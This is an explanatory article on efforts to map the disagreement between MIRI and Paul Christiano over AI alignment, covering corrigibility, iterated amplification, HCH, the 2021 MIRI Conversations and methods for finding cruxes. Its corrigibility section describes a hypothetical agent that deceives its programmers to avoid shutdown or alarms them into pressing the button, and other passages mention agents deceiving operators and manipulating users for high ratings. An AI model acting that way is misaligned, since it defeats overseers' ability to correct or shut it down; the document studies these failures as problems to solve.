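# Attempts to Find the Cruxes Between MIRI and Paul Christiano

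## The two positions and the people who tried to map them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to prevent AI systems that are smarter than people from causing a catastrophe. Paul Christiano is a researcher who works on the same problem. Since the mid-2010s, he and MIRI have disagreed about how hard the problem is and what kind of research would help. Other researchers and writers have tried to find the cruxes of the disagreement, meaning the beliefs that a person couldn't give up without changing their conclusion.

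MIRI employs people with differing views, and the view outsiders attribute to it is mostly that of co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, who later led the institute, and Benya Fallenstein. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. By late 2021, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, he was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and also advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

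MIRI and Christiano disagreed about where to start. MIRI leaned towards first working out the principles by which a reliable reasoner should operate, then building AI on them. Christiano leaned towards making machine-learned systems safe, on the assumption that powerful AI will come from machine learning. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a large network until it performs well, and nobody designs the reasoning inside. Christiano also set a demanding condition, that the safe version be nearly as capable as the unsafe version others could build with the same techniques.

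The two positions were never entirely separate. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced a second research agenda, on machine learning systems, and planned to spend about half its research time on it. MIRI's older, theoretical agenda cites Christiano's own work on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

### MIRI's programme

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its users or humanity want. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used "aligned" only for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Christiano told Filan that he means "intent alignment", in which the AI is trying to do what its user wants. An AI that wants the world full of paperclips fails by either definition. An assistant that tries to help but makes a disastrous mistake is aligned in Christiano's sense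 but not in MIRI's, so some apparent disagreements about whether alignment is feasible may come from defining the word differently.

Agent foundations is MIRI's programme of idealized mathematical models of reasoning and agency. MIRI adopted the name in July 2016, when it retitled its 2014 agenda to distinguish it from a new one, according to an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein explained the programme's aim with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player as a search through the tree of possible continuations. No computer can build the whole tree, but with this description a programmer knows what a practical shortcut is meant to approximate, and so has a reason to trust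 it. MIRI wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. One of its open problems was how an agent should reason about a world that contains itself, since the standard theory places the agent outside the world.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do the theory first, though they granted that in many fields application came before theory. They argued that testing cannot guarantee the behavior of a system that may find strategies its designers never imagined. Their example was a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves designs by trial and selection. Given the task of making an oscillator, it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein also allowed that early smarter-than-human systems might do part of the safety research, if people had reason to trust the results.

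Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and help its overseers stay in control. For Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a corrigible agent meets at least four requirements:

- it tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or switch it off;
- it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- it repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage;
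- it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it builds new agents.

Their example was a shutdown button. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for its ordinary work and 2 points for shutting down when someone presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. Its expected score is 6. A deception that lowers the work score to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10% raises the expected score to 8.3, so an agent that maximizes its score will deceive. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem, because the agent now gains by alarming its programmers into pressing the button. If shutdown earns exactly 10, the same as the best ordinary work, neither trick raises the expected score. These numbers are illustrative, but Soares and colleagues proved the general versions of both failures and gave matching rewards as a repair for this simple case. No proposal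 they examined had been shown to meet all their requirements, and they called even this small problem "wide-open".

Christiano later used "corrigibility" more loosely, to describe an assistant that has learnt that people want to stay informed and in control, and acts accordingly. When the two sides argue about whether corrigibility is achievable, often MIRI means a property that someone must design into an agent's goals, and Christiano means a disposition that training might produce.

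### Christiano's programme

Most writing on AI safety had assumed an agent with a goal. Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length, and pursues no long-term goal of its own. In his example, a machine called Arthur serves a man called Hugh. If Hugh grows apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a lazy assistant. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would instead have a motive to hide the error and work against its user.

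The weakness of the scheme is that Arthur does only what looks good to Hugh, so Arthur's decisions can be no better than Hugh's understanding allows. Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a human overseer and strengthening both together. He at first doubted that a blind search over possible programs, judged only by their behaviour, could produce such an agent. He later decided that it probably could, even with the gradient-based training used in modern machine learning, and handling that case became his main priority.

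Iterated amplification is Christiano's scheme for strengthening the overseer. A person works with several copies of the current AI, the AI learns to reproduce what the team can do, and the step repeats. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called the team Amplify^H(X), where H is the human and X the AI. One of their examples of a task too large for one person to judge was designing a city's transit system. H might split it into questions about routes, costs and passengers, put each one to a copy of X, and combine the answers. X then learns to give the team's answer directly. At first, X answers at random and can only learn what H knows unaided. Once X has learnt the simple answers, H can use them to work out slightly harder ones, which X then learns.

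The OpenAI team tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. The model trained this way learned almost as fast as one given the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved questions. However, a hand-written program took the human's place, and a computer could split the problems mechanically. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, which the scheme depends on.

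HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal that this training is supposed to approach. The name is a recursive acronym of a kind that Yudkowsky had suggested. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which Christiano first posted in January 2016, describes a person who answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. The person can thus consult a copy, who can consult another copy, and so on. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, explained the reasoning behind HCH to Filan (2021). One model of a good answer is what a human would say with more thought and resources, and the tree of copies is a way to make that specific.

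A mathematician in such a tree might see that three lemmas would settle a conjecture and hand each lemma to a copy, who could divide it further. When someone asked in the comments how far a tree ten levels deep could get if each person had one day and ten questions, Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity. He added that most people are less optimistic.

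### What both sides believe

The first of the maps (in what follows, a map is any text that claims to say where the two sides disagree) came from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI. She began with four background beliefs that she took Christiano and MIRI to share:

- Weak orthogonality: a highly intelligent agent can have a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
- Instrumental convergence: very advanced agents will by default gather resources and deceive their operators, because both help with almost any goal.
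- Edge instantiation: if an AI pushes a sensible-looking objective to its maximum, the result is usually strange and bad. Soares and colleagues imagined an AI that maximizes people's inner satisfaction, and so drugs them.
- Patch resistance: a fix for one specific failure leaves the underlying problem in place and invites another failure. If an agent has a reason to deceive and its programmers penalize deception, it will look for a kind of deception that the penalty does not cover.

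The attribution is Taylor's, but Christiano's own writing supports much of it. He and his co-authors at OpenAI warned that an AI maximizing users' reported satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings, which would be edge instantiation through deception.

Both sides also think that AI could ruin the human future. Christiano told Filan that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would destroy nearly all of its value. Yudkowsky is much gloomier, and the difference matters for what each would advise. According to MIRI's summary, in September 2021 he thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and saw almost no progress on alignment.

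### The mapmakers

The two sides had been answering each other in public before anyone else described the dispute. On Arbital, a website for explanatory articles that Yudkowsky helped to start, Christiano noted under one of his own essays that Yudkowsky objected to its optimism about robustness. The main attempts by others to map the disagreement run from 2017 to 2024:

- 2017: Jessica Taylor, at MIRI, sorted eighteen intuitions into those the two sides share, those behind agent foundations and those behind Christiano's work.
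- 2017: Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design of digital money, replied to Taylor with two axes of his own. They were how much help people need to work out their own values, and whether aligned AI can keep up with unaligned AI.
- 2018: Alex Zhu wrote a set of questions and answers on Christiano's research agenda.
- 2021–22: Richard Ngo, who moved to OpenAI at about this time, and Rohin Shah, at DeepMind, debated with Yudkowsky and wrote summaries of the arguments.
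- 2022: Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, retold parts of those debates for a wider readership.
- 2024: John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, described his "deltas" from Christiano and from Yudkowsky, by which he meant the small changes to his own model of the world that would make it give the other man's conclusions.

Few of these people were neutral. Taylor was describing her own employer, and she thanked Christiano and all three MIRI researchers for many conversations. Ngo and Shah worked at companies that were building the systems under discussion, and argued a side while summarizing. Dai thought both camps were too optimistic on both of his axes.

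A writer's affiliation is a poor guide to which side they favored, though. Taylor checked her account of the agent foundations intuitions with Soares, who confirmed that they resembled some of his main ones, but she ended up somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach. Writers who knew both sides could also ask them whether a description was right.

### The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

The largest single attempt began in September 2021, when MIRI opened several channels on the chat service Discord and invited researchers who disagreed with it to debate in writing. Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September. Christiano joined on 14 September to debate takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and his last exchange with Yudkowsky ran until 27 November. The page for the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, also lists Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity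 Institute, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and Shah. Others, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, joined some sessions.

Soares moderated the opening debate, although he was a party to the dispute, and he and Ngo kept running summaries in shared documents where others could comment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the logs, and Matthew Graves helped with the format (Bensinger, *2021 MIRI Conversations*). The editors fixed typos, moved some messages so that replies stood next to what they answered, and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited. MIRI called the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw" and put them on its own blog and three discussion forums. The last log went up on 28 February 2022, according to the audio edition, Audible's *2021 MIRI Conversations* (2025). Two days later, Christiano, Ngo, Shah, Soares and Yudkowsky took questions from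 readers on the forum LessWrong.

The format gave outsiders an unusually direct but difficult record. Yudkowsky admitted that his answers in the first session could look evasive, because he had come with points to make and Ngo had come with questions. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* calls the second Ngo debate frustrating because it spent too long on how to argue, and expresses a wish that Soares had kept the two men more firmly to the subject.

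Yudkowsky expected most people to read summaries of the debates, so at the top of the first log he asked summarizers not to call any point his "main idea" or "primary argument". He wanted them to write instead that he had replied with a certain point or tried a certain counterargument. He explained that what he says in a conversation depends on where the other person is stuck, so summarizers who present one reply as his central reason are often wrong about what he thinks.

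## What a crux is and how to test a claimed one

To call a belief someone's crux is to claim that they would reach a different conclusion without it. The fact that they stated the belief in a debate doesn't establish this, because what someone says in a debate may not be the reason they hold their view.

Every crux is therefore specific to one person and one conclusion. MIRI and Christiano disagree about at least two questions: how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and which research would help prevent one. A belief can be a crux for one of these but not the other. For instance, a MIRI researcher might come to think catastrophe is unlikely and still think theory is the most useful thing to work on.

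### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches double crux, a technique for disagreements, at its workshops on reasoning. As Duncan Sabien (2017) described it in *Double crux*, two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B that they also disagree about. Each must be ready to change their mind about A if they learn they were wrong about B. In Sabien's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

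Once they have found B, the two people agree that if B is true, so is A, and if B is false, so is A's negation. Sabien counts this as success even before they settle B, because they now share a causal belief and can look at the evidence. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Double Crux* objected that these conditionals make A and B equivalent, and asked how an equivalent statement could explain anything. But B can still be easier to check. If two people agree that a liquid is an acid exactly when it turns litmus paper red, they have learned little about acids, but they can settle whether a particular liquid is one by dipping the paper.

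In *Double Crux*, a later chapter for CFAR's handbook, Sabien acknowledged that the technique had not yet been formally studied. He also warned that two people may come to agree about a supposed crux and then find that one of them hasn't changed their mind about the original question. In that case it was never that person's crux, even if they sincerely thought it was.

The wiki page *List of disagreements in AI safety* uses "cruxes" in another sense, to mean the minimal set of questions that determines the answers to all the others. Such a list can help organize a field, but because its cruxes belong to a subject rather than a person, it doesn't show what would change Yudkowsky's mind.

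### Deltas

John Wentworth does not naturally think in cruxes. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he asked readers to imagine two people's views of the world as computer programs that are identical except for one parameter, which is 5 in one and 0.3 in the other. Because other calculations depend on that parameter, the programs may give different values for many variables, and the two people may seem to disagree about almost everything.

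A delta is one or a few small differences of this kind. Wentworth compared it to the do() operation in Judea Pearl's causal models, where you set a variable by hand and let everything downstream of it change.

A crux only has to change one person's conclusion, while a delta has to reproduce all or most of the other person's model. Suppose someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe would change their mind if they thought governments were about to ban large training runs. Whether a ban is coming is a crux for them, but it is not a delta, because believing that a ban was coming would not make them think about AI the way Christiano does.

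Wentworth wrote a companion post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His delta from Yudkowsky concerns whether an AI would think in concepts that people share, and his delta from Christiano concerns how easily people can check a solution. Both posts compare someone else's model with Wentworth's own, and neither compares Yudkowsky with Christiano directly. To get from Yudkowsky's model to Christiano's, a reader would have to reverse the change about concepts and then make the change about checking. This works only if the rest of Wentworth's model roughly matches what both men believe.

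### The Ideological Turing Test

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed the Ideological Turing Test to find out whether someone understands a view they reject. It tests whether they can state that view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it. He based it on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which.

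Caplan was answering Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but that conservatives cannot do the reverse. On the economics site Econlib (2011), Caplan offered to join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan thought the comparison was fair only between people in the same field, since a novelist's failure to explain Keynesian economics would prove little.

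Ilya Somin, a libertarian legal scholar, tried the test by presenting liberal arguments to his readers. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he reported that more people thought he had failed than succeeded, partly, he thought, because his readers knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. Maps of the MIRI dispute have the same problem, because readers often know where the writer stands. It is also hard to assemble a jury when the view belongs to one man.

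Wentworth says in both posts that he is not attempting an "Intellectual Turing Test", a variant name for the Ideological Turing Test, and that he will use his own usual frames. His account could therefore predict what Christiano concludes and still sound wrong to Christiano. Conversely, a good mimic could repeat Christiano's arguments convincingly without knowing which of them Christiano's conclusion rests on.

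### Four tests

In what follows, each proposed crux faces four tests:

1. Do both sides accept the description of their own view?
2. Would swapping the belief move the conclusion?
3. Does the crux predict different observations?
4. Do independent mapmakers find the same one?

Both sides have to accept the description because either can be wrong about the other. A comment under Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky, evidently by Yudkowsky, agrees with part of the account but attributes more of the disagreement to the commenter's doubt that machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect it to either, so he doubted that much of their disagreement lay there. When LessWrong featured Wentworth's post about Christiano, it encouraged someone on the other side, perhaps at ARC, to say whether the description was accurate. Without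 that confirmation, the description is still a guess, as Wentworth calls it.

Swapping the belief tests whether the conclusion depends on it. Pablo relates cruxes to "true rejections" in an entry for the Effective Altruism Forum. Critics often raise an objection that is not their true rejection, meaning that they would still reject the view if someone fully answered the objection. One can ask people what would change their minds, but they may not know.

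Stated probabilities are another way to check a claimed crux. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe, and 60% confident in the belief that a map names as their crux. If learning that this belief was false would lower their confidence in catastrophe to below 50%, their overall confidence must be below 80%, even if they are certain of catastrophe when the belief is true (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%). Someone at 90% must therefore have other grounds for expecting catastrophe, so the map is wrong about their crux.

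Two people can also agree on a double crux and have no way to settle it. Sabien advises them to continue from B to a C or a D until they reach something they can research or test. He considers "uniforms make students feel better about themselves" a start, but would prefer a claim that someone could measure. Finding a testable claim is harder with AI, since much of the dispute is about superintelligent systems that nobody has built. *List of disagreements in AI safety* criticizes the debaters for relying on very few examples, such as the difference between humans and chimpanzees and the Go program AlphaGo. To be useful before superintelligent systems exist, a crux has to lead the two sides to different predictions about the weaker systems that come first.

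If several people look for the crux separately and find the same one, it is less likely to reflect one writer's habits of thought. However, few of the people who have mapped this disagreement worked separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence. They may also use different names for the same belief, or the same name for different beliefs, so it is safer to compare what the proposed cruxes imply rather than their names.

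### An invented example

How much a swapped belief changes the conclusion depends on whose model it is put into. Suppose two people, A and B, think AI causes a catastrophe only if three independent steps all happen. A gives each step a probability of 0.9, so A's probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. B gives each step 0.5, so B's probability is 0.125. The difference is 0.604.

If B adopts A's figure for one step, B's total rises to 0.225, which closes 17% of the gap. If A instead adopts B's figure for one step, A's total falls to 0.405, which closes 54% of it. A step matters more to someone who thinks the other steps are likely. The figure for the step changes by 0.4 in both cases, but A multiplies that change by 0.81, the chance A gives to the other two steps both happening, while B multiplies it by only 0.25.

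| Steps at 0.9 | Steps at 0.5 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (A's view) | 0 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.225 |
| 0 | 3 (B's view) | 0.125 |

This asymmetry appears in percentage points but not in ratios, because each swap multiplies or divides the total by 1.8, whoever makes it. Percentage points are the better measure for deciding how much effort to spend on prevention, because the expected harm from a catastrophe is proportional to its probability.

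Now suppose A and B are arguing about whether a catastrophe is more likely than not. Every step is a crux for A, who would drop below 50% after giving up any one of the three figures, but none is a crux for B, who would stay below 50% even after accepting two of A's figures. So they have no double crux, although they disagree about every step. If they are arguing about whether the risk is above 30%, no single step is a crux for either of them, because each would have to change two figures to change sides. CFAR advises people in this position, with perhaps "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", to say so and continue in whatever way seems best.

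Even if the steps are independent of each other, A's three estimates may not be. They might all come from one earlier belief, such as that people handle new dangers badly. If giving up that belief changed all three of A's figures to B's, A's overall estimate would fall from 0.729 to 0.125. The belief would then be a crux for A on either question and, at least in this small model, a delta in Wentworth's sense. Someone who mapped only the three steps would miss this belief.

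### When there is no crux to find

Gregory Lewis argued in *Contra double crux* (2017) that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ. What changes one person's mind may not change the other's, and people may agree on which side a consideration supports but disagree about how strongly it does so. Lewis thought good philosophers handle disagreement much better by other methods.

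His objection is strongest for people who hold a conclusion for many weak reasons, since they could lose any one of them and keep the conclusion. The same problem can arise with only two strong reasons. In an example from the online essay *Death by a Single Cut*, a person in the Pacific Northwest believes there is no monkey in the closet, both because monkeys don't live in that region and because the person has looked inside. If either reason were refuted, the other would still support the belief, so neither is a crux. The essay recommends making only one's strongest argument, but someone who did so here would mislead others about what could change their mind.

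Reliance on intuition also makes cruxes hard to identify. According to *List of disagreements in AI safety*, disputes in the field often seem to come down to differences in intuition, which an outsider can hardly work on without access to Yudkowsky's or Christiano's brain. If someone can't say why they believe something, their crux may not be among the beliefs they state.

Lewis is probably right that strict double cruxes are uncommon, but we can still measure how much each reason contributes to a belief, even when losing any one reason wouldn't overturn it. In the comments on Riggs's *Finding Cruxes* (2019), a reader called Gurkenglas suggested taking each subset of a person's reasons and asking how likely they would find the belief if they had only that subset. Three reasons would require eight questions, which is manageable, but eight would require 256, so in practice someone would first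 have to pick out the most important reasons.

Intuitions are harder to weigh this way, but people who can't explain an intuition can often say what they expect to happen. Sabien recommends asking for this when "why?" gets no useful answer. A person who can't explain their support for school uniforms can still describe how they think uniforms would improve the school. A commenter on *Double Crux* suggested treating the feeling itself as the crux and asking what experience produced it. Someone who says that uniforms help students' self-respect may be remembering their own school days, and others can then ask how typical that experience was.

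The same approach can work for AI if the two intuitions lead to different expectations about systems people will be able to examine. If they lead to the same expectations about everything short of superintelligence, a map of the disagreement may describe both intuitions correctly and still give nobody a reason to switch.

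## Whether intelligence has a simple theory that safety needs

Taylor based her 2017 map on intuitions because she thought people could agree more easily on how compelling an intuition is than on whether a whole research programme is sound. She called the machine-learned AI that Christiano wanted to align "messy" and the theory-based AI that MIRI wanted to develop "principled".

The first four beliefs on her list are shared, numbers 5 to 10 lead to agent foundations, and numbers 11 to 18 lead to Christiano's approach. MIRI described the map in its *February 2017 Newsletter* as an outline of some of the reasons for the two research directions.

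### The case for theory

MIRI's side of the list starts from what Taylor calls a cognitive reduction. When a question is confusing, you ask which algorithm in a person's head would produce that confusion. She thought the philosopher Daniel Dennett had explained free will this way, and that most discussions of free will stay confused because people don't use his method. As an argument, intuitions 5 to 9 run roughly as follows:

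1. Problems that look messy often have simple principles behind them, and a cognitive reduction can find those principles.
2. Researchers who skip this step leave the confusing part inside a box. They can train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true and still not know how anyone should assign probabilities to unproven statements.
3. Mainstream AI research will therefore teach us little about the confusing parts of intelligence.
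4. If we had an idealized algorithm for intelligence, we could explain why an AI that approximates it does what it does.
5. Without one, we have no such explanation, and it is hard to imagine a different one that would justify calling the AI aligned.

So researchers should look for the idealized algorithm. Taylor's example of step 4 is minimax, which chooses the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone could in principle have discovered it by watching how people think ahead in games, and a programmer who uses it can explain why the machine made its move.

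The argument depends most on step 5, where our failure to imagine another reason for confidence is taken as a sign that there isn't one. Someone who expected to get that confidence by testing a trained network or inspecting its internals could accept the first four steps and reject the conclusion.

MIRI calls much of this work highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, it requires theoretical knowledge of how to design agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned.

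### The case for aligning what already works

Christiano's side of the list starts from his experience of technical research. Its main line of argument is this:

1. Almost every technical problem is either solvable with reasonable effort or impossible for a reason that someone can state.
2. A good way to work on alignment is therefore to alternate between proposing solutions and looking for a fundamental obstruction, a reason why a whole class of solutions must fail.
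3. Safety researchers are a small share of all AI researchers, so they are unlikely to invent the most capable techniques. Aligned AI will fall behind unless it uses whatever techniques work best.
4. Good reasoning may be as messy in its details as biology. The success of deep learning suggests that machines usually get good rules of reasoning by learning them.
5. Nobody has yet found a fundamental obstruction to turning any capable technique into an equally capable aligned one.

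So researchers should try that first. Taylor illustrates an obstacle with a program that learns to predict one quantity from another. Mathematicians can guarantee that the program will do well on new cases that resemble its training cases. They can't guarantee this for recognizably different cases, because the available information doesn't show which models will do well on them.

Under Christiano's strategy, even failure is useful, because a clearly stated obstruction would show researchers which weaker goal to aim for and would help persuade AI developers to coordinate. Taylor thought Christiano's research looked optimistic partly because he was following this strategy, so a reader could mistake his choice of method for a prediction that it would succeed.

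Intuition 14 concerns what the AI should pursue. Christiano hoped an AI could serve people's "narrow" values, roughly the particular things they want now, without anyone first solving decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. People may not have a decision theory themselves, yet they help one another. Taylor thought MIRI was wary because the idea is vague, and the old confusions might come back once someone tried to make it precise. She expected narrow values to avoid these confusions but suspected they would be hard to formalize.

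Her own main worry about Christiano's programme was its breadth. He wants a method that works for any capable technique, which could be far harder than MIRI's task of finding one good AI design.

Soares had confirmed MIRI's half of the list, but Taylor offered the other half only as what she thought Christiano believed. Christiano later supported part of it. In August 2019 he told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, that many randomly chosen algorithm problems are impossible, and that of the rest, many take a year, many others take ten or a hundred years, and few take a huge effort. This is very close to step 1, and he used it to explain why he expected alignment to be easier than MIRI did.

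### Where the two lists meet

Intuition 10, which Taylor thought was particularly important, is that simple rules of reasoning can work even on questions whose answers nobody can check quickly. She defines a "learning problem" as a task for which people could score the AI's answer with less than about two weeks of labor. Predicting the state of a faraway galaxy isn't a learning problem, because nobody can go and look, but scientists still make such predictions using methods they developed on things they could check.

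A competitive AI needs rules like these. A brute-force search might find them by selecting programs that do well on small tasks, but some of those programs could have goals of their own. Taylor gave the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. Some of those programs might contain agents that predict well to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions.

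According to Taylor, Christiano mostly agreed with intuition 10 and favored a theoretical approach to the problem, though a different one from MIRI's. She called this convergence a great deal of progress. Her tentative plan was for theorists to find an algorithm that reasons well but is too slow to run, and for something like Christiano's training scheme to turn it into a practical system.

If she was right about Christiano, the two sides can't have disagreed only about whether good reasoning has simple rules. He could accept that some simple rules generalize and still doubt that MIRI's problems were the ones to solve.

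### Wei Dai's two axes

Dai's reply to Taylor did not address the nature of intelligence. He called the first of his two axes "metaphilosophical paternalism", meaning how much outside support and correction people need before they can work out what they really value, which includes answering philosophical questions about consciousness and population ethics. In Dai's account, MIRI thinks people need a lot. Yudkowsky had proposed that AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and thought better. MIRI considered this hard but probably not what would stop them.

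Christiano had moved in the other direction. In 2012 he imagined a person reflecting in a sheltered simulation, but in the proposals Dai was answering, people live among superintelligent AIs and have to judge possibly manipulative messages under time pressure. Dai didn't understand why either side was so hopeful. Philosophers have no experiments or proofs to bring them back into agreement, and he expected something like Yudkowsky's proposal to take many decades to build even after someone found a workable approach.

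A commenter suggested avoiding the problem by having the AI keep a group of people safe in a sealed "box" for a hundred years and then let them decide what to do with the resources it had gathered. The AI would have to understand what keeps the box secure, but not philosophy. Dai answered that a box of people is harder to defend than an AI, which can copy itself and move to safer hardware. An attacker might also find a loophole in the AI's understanding of "secure".

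On the other axis, whether aligned AI can compete, Christiano was trying to make aligned AI that matches unaligned AI, while MIRI was trying to make aligned AI that beats it. Dai thought both aims too hopeful, because an AI that serves complicated human values is itself more complicated and therefore takes more resources to design, maintain and defend. He was also skeptical of looking for fundamental obstructions. He argued that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody will prove them impossible, but that they will take longer to build for many messy reasons.

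Both axes would remain even if researchers discovered a complete theory of intelligence. People couldn't learn what they value from the theory, and an AI built on it might still be finished too late.

### Dewey's assessment

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed HRAD in 2017. Open Philanthropy had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for the research. No attempt seemed to capture MIRI's views well, so Dewey fell back on a simple argument. At some point people will no longer be able to intervene in an advanced AI. If its builders lack a satisfying description of how it should reason, they will make mistakes, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. In this argument, basic understanding protects against failures nobody has thought of, so the case for the research doesn't depend on any particular failure.

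Dewey agreed with much of this. He found the existing theories of ideal reasoning unsatisfying, and thought everyone should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they could describe what it was doing in a way that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that HRAD would provide such a description. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a working AI system. The best-known possible example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he thought MIRI was promising much more than that.

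Dewey also gave weight to other people's opinions. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers on HRAD, and had consulted its own technical advisors. The results suggested that this work had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other technical research. Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put academics off. He believed something like this had happened in philosophy, where MIRI's decision theory had won few supporters even though he thought it was very good. But the AI reviewers generally seemed to understand the papers, and AI researchers were taking up other MIRI ideas such as corrigibility, so he took their lack of interest in HRAD more seriously.

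Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help people build aligned AI if researchers did relatively little other alignment work, and about a 10% chance after accounting for other work. As an alternative, he mainly had in mind training AI to reason as people do or in ways they approve of, an idea he drew largely from Christiano's writing.

These figures allow a rough test of Dewey's cruxes. If he lost faith in the alternatives, he would return to about 20%, still far from MIRI's view. To move closer, he would also have to believe that the theory would apply to real systems. He wasn't sure that he and MIRI disagreed much about whether it would, and thought they might disagree more about the alternatives.

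Issawiki's *Something like realism about rationality* quotes a reply in which Soares couldn't tell whether Dewey had misunderstood what Soares meant by "basic insights" or doubted that principled justifications help engineers build reliable systems. Soares expected HRAD to help in a general way. He thought a better understanding of how to reason about things that didn't happen, for example, would help people understand the first very capable AIs and so notice many kinds of failure.

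### Realism about rationality

In September 2018 Ngo named the suspected disagreement "realism about rationality". He described a realist as someone who thinks intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the whole animal and its whole environment.

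Ngo thought a realist would tend to believe, for instance, that there is an ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are a serious fault even if they never harm the person who has them. He doubted this outlook, mainly because intelligence is messy in both animals and neural networks, and he connected this doubt to his skepticism about agent foundations.

Many readers answered him. One argued that a general theory is usually simpler than a description of any particular case, so there could be a fairly simple theory of intelligence even though brains are complicated. Another pointed out that better algorithms are often more complex. The method schools teach for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps. Methods that take about n^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about n^2.4 are much more complicated still. If reasoning is like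 that, a theory of simple ideal reasoners may not help much in understanding the best practical ones.

Another reply was an analogy with flight. The workings of a bird are very hard to explain, but engineers who can't explain them still build aircraft that fly faster and carry more, and an aircraft can be simpler and more reliable than a bird. On this view, the fact that brains and trained networks are messy doesn't show that nobody could build a cleaner kind of AI.

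Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, raised the objection that matters most for mapping the disagreement. He said that realism about rationality was not his crux, and that others who thought it was theirs were probably mistaken. He considered rationality more like fitness than momentum. But biologists would still want the theory of evolution, which includes fitness, even though it doesn't let them calculate an animal's prospects. Demski wanted a comparable theory of agents. He was still confused about what reasoning and agency are, and safety work seemed fairly hopeless to him while that confusion lasted.

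Shah took up the argument from the other side, and broke MIRI's apparent confidence into three claims:

- people can learn more about how ideal agents reason;
- this would let them build AI that they understand better than today's;
- they can do it in time to affect real systems.

Shah, a leading critic, agreed with the first claim, somewhat agreed with the second and rejected the third. Demski, a MIRI researcher, was also pessimistic about the third, but he worked as if it were true because he was even more pessimistic about building safe AI without that understanding. Both doubted that the theory would arrive in time, and much of their disagreement was about how bad the prospects were without it.

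They still disagreed about how useful a rough theory can be. Shah compared technology to a tower in which engineers build each layer on the one below. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python never has to think about the circuits, because the layers beneath almost always do exactly what they should. Shah thought people could build such towers only on very precise theories, and that a rough theory could help only with questions close to its subject. Demski proposed a different way to gain confidence, taken from computer security, where an engineer doesn't need an exact model of every attacker, only an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true.

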